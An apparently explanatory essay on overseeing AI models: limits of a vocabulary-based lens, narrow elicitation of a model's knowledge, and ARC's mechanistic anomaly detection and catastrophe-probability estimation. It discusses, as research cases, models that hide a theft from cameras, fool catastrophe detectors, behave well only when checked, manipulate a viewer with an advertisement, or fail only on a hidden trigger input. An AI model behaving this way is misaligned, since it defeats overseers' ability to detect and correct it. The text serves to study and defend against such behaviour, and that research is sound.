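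Nanda expects the lens to help auditors think of hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms. It can miss things partly because it can name only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. Many models split a number such as 22 into two digits, so the lens would have no entry for it even though the model probably represents it as one thing. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions that handle longer phrases, but a longer list of existing phrases would still lack one for a concept that nobody has described.

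Nanda also explains why a model would represent a concept in the shared form that the lens detects. If many parts of a network produce a concept and many others use it, a shared representation is useful, just as a standard format is useful to programmers. If only one part produces the concept and only one other part uses it, the shared form is unnecessary, and the lens may not find the concept. The lens could miss a dangerous concept for this reason, particularly if the model uses it only in rare situations.

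## Two ways to use a model's internals without learning its concepts

An overseer may be able to prevent a harm without naming the concept behind it. The owners of the vault, for example, could reject a plan if they knew only that the diamond would be gone. Narrow elicitation therefore translates only the part of the model's knowledge needed to answer ordinary questions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now hopes to avoid even that translation by calculating from a network's structure how often it will fail catastrophically.

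### Asking only questions that people already understand

Narrow elicitation is consistent with the first two premises of the case against interpretability, that the model may think in alien concepts and that people can read it only by relating its internals to concepts they have. It conflicts with the third, that an overseer can read nothing useful where the model's concepts don't match hers, because a calculation on unfamiliar variables may still give the answer, as it did in the two-bit vault. The overseer needs a translation only from the model's variables to her own, and only for the concepts in her question.

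The method covers only unambiguous questions that people can already ask. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model "knows", so they rely on cases clear enough that nobody would dispute them.

Suppose cameras show people leading healthy, ordinary lives in a world that AI systems largely run. The natural explanation is that the people are well and the cameras work. But the same pictures could come from a camera pointed at a screen, from actors, or from people whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. In each case, someone did extra work to make things look normal, since a faked picture could have shown anything. The overseer needs to know whether the natural explanation is true. If it isn't, she doesn't need to know the real one, which may involve technology she has never heard of. Even if the reporter said that the pictures looked normal "by chance", she would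 know that something was wrong.

In one of their cases, an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no variable for a solid object. A person asks whether the chair in front of her at 7:06 is the one she sat in a minute earlier. The reporter should say yes if nobody has touched the chair, and no if somebody has swapped it for a lookalike, however strange the method. If somebody replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, it is unclear whether it is the same chair, and the reporter need not settle the matter. But it is clear that the chair looks the same because somebody chose matching parts, so the reporter must not say that it looks the same because chairs hardly change in a minute.

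The miasma case is harder because the human concept is mistaken. The overseers believe that bad air, which they call miasma, causes flu, while the AI's model of the world includes viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes, because something real caused the outbreak and "miasma" is the overseers' word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say no, even though the overseers would see the same pattern of illness. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a failure of the method, because the theory of miasma is too crude to give clear answers. But the case shows a weakness of narrow elicitation. Overseers who hear that miasma was present may perfume the room but keep shaking hands, which can spread the virus. They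 would do better to let the AI propose a remedy and ask whether the guests will recover.

In another case, somebody has put tiny machines in Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number, and the machines tip him towards 7. People have no explanation for such choices beyond chance, so the reporter may say that the choice was random. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People would explain this by saying that he learned the answer and remembers it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers it and produced the answer, the reporter would be wrong to say that Bob remembered. Narrow elicitation therefore exposes the machines only when they interfere with something people have an explanation for.

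When it is unclear whether a concept applies to an object, the overseer can ask about the object's history. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, for example, people may disagree about whether it is really a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry comes from a plant that grew from another plant's seed, in a line going back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The reporter may be unable to explain how the AI made its strawberry, but it can say that the strawberry has no such history.

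### Whether human concepts stretch far enough

Some alignment researchers object that extending a concept to a new situation requires knowing what people value. For example, a robot surgeon might offer to turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would be healthy, but the dog would starve, because the molecules in living things have a particular handedness and no food now on Earth could sustain a mirrored dog. Moving the dog across the room would do no harm, and neither would mirroring a diamond. Which changes matter depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds. Yet the reporter is deliberately trained only on questions of fact, so that people can apply their own values to its answers. The critics conclude that a reporter could learn people's present concepts perfectly without learning how people would revise them.

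In a more formal version of the objection, a method starts from a set of cases people can label without error. It always finds a reporter that never outputs yes when the true answer is no, and that outputs yes for at least one case outside the set. People can add the new cases to the set and run the method again. Because no reporter outputs a false yes, counting a yes from any of them as a yes introduces no errors. As long as people can keep finding predictors that compute something relevant, the process need not stop until it has covered every case.

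A method that worked slightly beyond what people can check would therefore work everywhere beyond it, even in situations where people would have to revise their concepts. It would somehow have to learn human values from a limited set of factual questions. A method that stopped where a concept no longer applies would seem to require the same knowledge of human values to identify that point. The critics doubt that any method could acquire this knowledge, though they have not proved it impossible.

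The argument seems to shift from questions that have a definite answer in every case under consideration to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. If nobody can say whether a diamond ground to dust is "still there", that case should not have been among the cases considered. The process could cover every clear case and stop there. A planner could then look only for plans where the answer is clearly yes. Christiano and colleagues rely on this when they say that something has already gone wrong if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy.

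The argument also depends on the method never making a mistake. If each round had a 1 percent chance of letting in a false yes, a hundred rounds would be free of errors only about 37 percent of the time. People using such a method would have good reason to stop early. So the argument is mainly an objection to a perfect guarantee, and a reporter could be very useful without one.

The critics can still reply that the reporter has to identify which cases are clear. The dog's health looks like a clear case to somebody who has never heard of molecular handedness. This is a serious problem for the question "Is the dog healthy?", but the owner could also ask whether the dog will be alive in a month. That question requires no knowledge of molecules, and the answer is plainly no. She could also reject any plan that gives the dog's body an unusual history, though the same rule would reject the harmless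 mirror-image diamond. Careful overseers can probably avoid most such traps this way, but they would also turn down some good plans that a less careful rival would use.

### Harms that no human question picks out

Asking whether the dog will survive works because the harm eventually shows up as something people can describe, as many unfamiliar harms do. For example, people who had never heard of the ozone layer could have asked a good predictor whether a new refrigerant would lead to more skin cancer, and recognized a bad answer without knowing the chemistry.

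Other harms change the people who would have to notice them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants only to increase the number of paperclips. Five years later, a woman who watched it decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. She never seems unwell, and she approves of the result. Because no human concept distinguishes the advertisement's effect from ordinary chance, the reporter may treat it as chance, as it did with Bob's choice of 7.

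The proposal is meant to avoid asking the AI about manipulation at all. A person today judges only what might happen to her over the next day, such as whether she eats or gets hurt, and doesn't have to evaluate the distant future. She chooses the person she would most like to decide for her from the possible future people the AI considers, who are usually versions of herself. That person chooses the next, and so on, and the AI takes the action it predicts the last of them would like. Later people in the chain may have learned concepts she lacks, which would let them judge outcomes she can't. The AI doesn't need to predict their opinions in detail, because its main task is to keep people safe and gain influence they can use once they have decided what they want.

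This proposal assumes that an AI can keep people fairly safe and happy while it competes for influence, and that people are content to have it wait for their decisions. It also assumes that people grow wiser and that small errors at each step don't add up and lead them astray. Christiano and colleagues point out that people already face this risk of accumulating errors every day, with or without AI.

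The advertisement threatens the proposal because it corrupts somebody later in the chain. The proposed answer is to compare possible futures. Suppose the woman might see any one of a thousand advertisements and has no preference among them beforehand. In 999 of the resulting futures she considers a life of making paperclips absurd, and in one she loves it. If the AI gives weight to all the futures that look equally good to her now, the one in which she loves making paperclips counts for very little. Nobody has to detect or understand the manipulation. The comparison relies on such manipulation being rare unless somebody selects for it.

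But unusual results are not always bad. Suppose that most changes to the composition of the air would drive people mad, too gradually for an observer to notice. If the AI considered every possible mixture, sanity would be the unusual result. Christiano and colleagues propose giving special weight to the conditions people are adapted to. That seems sensible, but the AI would then have to judge well which conditions matter, as well as answer narrow questions honestly. It would also have to say what would have happened if other agents, some perhaps cleverer than itself, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could get such answers from the AI, and present the idea only as their best guess.

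Narrow elicitation could therefore protect people from many dangers they don't understand, if someone finds a way to train an honest reporter. It would protect them much less against changes to their own judgement.

### Calculating with explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current programme rejects the second premise, that interpretability works by matching a model's internals to concepts the overseer already has. *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls its aim a "non-human understanding" of neural networks. The explanation of a network might be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, but an algorithm would use it to calculate something people want to know.

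The programme grew partly out of mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC proposed in 2022 as another approach to the vault problem. Normally, the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a diamond is there. Suppose an algorithm has a formal explanation of this forecast. After a concealed theft, the forecast is the same, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it. The algorithm can flag that the picture has an unusual cause without having a concept of diamonds or theft.

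To turn this into a training method, let M(x) be what the model does when given input x. A catastrophe detector C returns 1 if it judges the result catastrophic and 0 if it does not. A second detector, A, returns 1 when C has returned 0 for an unusual reason. Developers then train the model to minimise the average of

max{C(M(x)), A(x)}.

This penalises both visible catastrophes and results that look safe for an unfamiliar reason. The Alignment Research Center hopes to make C good enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately trying, since a deliberate attempt should show up as a different mechanism.

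The method may reject a harmless new plan along with the concealed theft, because harmless plans can also work for unusual reasons. More fundamentally, nobody has defined mathematically when two results occur for the same reason. The ARC researcher who described the programme in 2026 writes that he cannot begin to say how the method would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic, but the organisation has mostly set the method aside to work on explaining why models perform well.

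In the ARC researcher's account, the hoped-for procedure begins while the model is still training. An algorithm watches for structure as it forms in the weights and turns what it finds into "advice", a formal description that a second algorithm, the estimator, can use. The estimator also receives the weights and a description D of the inputs the model is likely to meet. From these it calculates the probability of catastrophe:

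p = E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

E is the average over all such inputs. Developers then adjust the weights to reduce p, as they would any other measure of error.

A small circuit shows what advice does. It takes three random bits and outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each of these two conditions holds a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats them as independent will put the probability of outputting 1 at 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The advice "both conditions depend on x₂" lets the estimator correct its mistake without anyone having to know what x₂ stands for.

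### How this differs from testing many inputs

Estimating how often a model fails by running it on random inputs requires assuming that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it avoids this assumption and is derived from the structure of the computation, though ARC has no exact definition of the term.

Suppose a network takes inputs of 20 bits, so there are about a million possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. A tester tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator without further advice may correct the rough estimate only for the 100 inputs tested, which gives an average of 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. The sampling estimate is probably closer to the truth. But ARC's researchers believe that if the network does output 1 every time, there is a reason, and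 that a mechanistic estimator given this reason as advice would also estimate 1. Their caution about generalizing from samples makes more sense for a model that may have learned in training to behave well whenever somebody is checking.

The advantage should be greatest for rare events. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate how often it happens. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

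ARC wants to watch training because a finished network may be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would reveal nothing more than running the model. But an observer who watched all of training would have seen the model learn each piece of knowledge. The ARC researcher gives the example of a model learning that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. This fact would become part of the advice when the model learned it, so the estimator could use it even if no person knew it.

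This is meant to answer the worry that training a network may be far more efficient than human science. People wouldn't have to rediscover what the model knows, because a similar automated search would find the model and the explanation together. The Alignment Research Center hopes that producing the explanation would take at most a constant multiple of the computation used for training. If it took the same amount, the total computation would double. That would fail the strictest form of the competitiveness requirement, but many developers might accept it to avoid a catastrophe.

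### Results on small networks

So far the method works on simple networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running it on any. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.)

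The method starts with statistics of the inputs, called cumulants, and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn. The simplest version tracks little more than the mean of each activation. More detailed versions track how pairs of activations vary together, then groups of three or four. Cumulants beyond the second order measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

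Let n be the number of units in each layer and ε² the mean squared error the researchers will accept. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the number of layers is fixed, ε is small enough and each unit applies a polynomial function to its input. The method is therefore faster than sampling when the network is wide enough, but it performs poorly on deep networks.

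The experiments used networks 256 units wide. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was roughly 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling.

The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that the average to be estimated could be read as a small probability, and allowed the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events rarer than about one in 5,695, an estimate from that many samples is worse than guessing zero. The new method's typical error was still below 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer, or about one in 570,000. It beat every other method they tried until the events were nearly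 10,000 times rarer.

These results are impressive for a task where almost everyone uses sampling. But a random network has no knowledge or plans, so the experiments cannot show whether the method would detect the influence of an alien concept. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as training makes the weights less random. To address this, they propose treating a trained network's weights as a structured part plus a random part, but they have not worked this out.

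Trained networks are much harder. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training had changed only the final set of weights. The center's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of tiny models for researchers to explain. One has just 432 weights, while frontier models may have trillions, and the center wrote that matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

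In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's new executive director divides the programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not. He notes that nobody can currently predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve a simple class of mathematical problems without running it. He gives the programme about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI broadly surpasses people. If the approach fails, he thinks this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

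### What people would still have to specify

Even a perfect estimator would need somebody to define C and D. Suppose the owners of the vault define a catastrophe as "the camera shows an empty pedestal". Visible thefts occur once in a million runs and concealed thefts once in a thousand. The estimator will correctly report a probability of one in a million. Its advice may fully describe the concealed thefts, but the owners' definition excludes them. Training the model to reduce the reported probability will make visible thefts rarer but may not affect concealed ones. The programme could spare people from having to understand how a model causes harm, but they would still have to define the harm.

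The ARC researcher says the programme needs a mathematically defined function, C, that scores the model's outputs or, perhaps, states of the world. If C scores outputs, developers could build it from existing AI systems that investigate whether the model has done anything suspicious, but a more capable model might fool those systems. If C scores states of the world, somebody has to specify which states contain a diamond or a living person. Specifying them in the model's own variables brings back the translation problem that narrow elicitation is supposed to solve.

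He calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. The version he finds most plausible is an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. This closely resembles Christiano and colleagues' 2021 proposal and has the same weakness. The AI must improve the world by the user's eventual judgement without influencing that judgement in its own favour, as the paperclip advertisement does. Mechanistic anomaly detection might help, since it could flag a world that looks good for an unusual reason, but nobody yet knows how to do it.

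The distribution of inputs is probably less of a problem. Developers can't learn from a model's weights how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships, so they have to collect examples. The ARC researcher accepts sampling for this purpose. Training has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the inputs that way unless someone has tampered with the data. People can also supply examples without having a concept for every pattern in them.

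Inputs that nobody has seen are more worrying. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that behaves catastrophically only when shown the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for people to factor. Developers could never find this input by sampling, so D must be able to include inputs that nobody can produce. If D leaves them out, the estimate will be reassuring but won't account for this kind of failure.

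People would also have to trust advice they cannot read. The Alignment Research Center doesn't require the estimator to verify the advice, because some true facts about how training chose the weights may have no short proof. Overseers would rely on the procedure that wrote the advice, which they could test on small networks and perhaps prove reliable on average. That seems safer than trusting an AI assistant's explanation, because nobody has rewarded the procedure for sounding convincing. But average reliability is not enough once developers train a model against the estimate, since training may find the cases where the estimate is too low. Overseers also couldn't check the most important estimates directly. They could test a claimed probability of one in a million by running the model many millions of times, but for one in 10¹⁸ they would have to rely on the theory.
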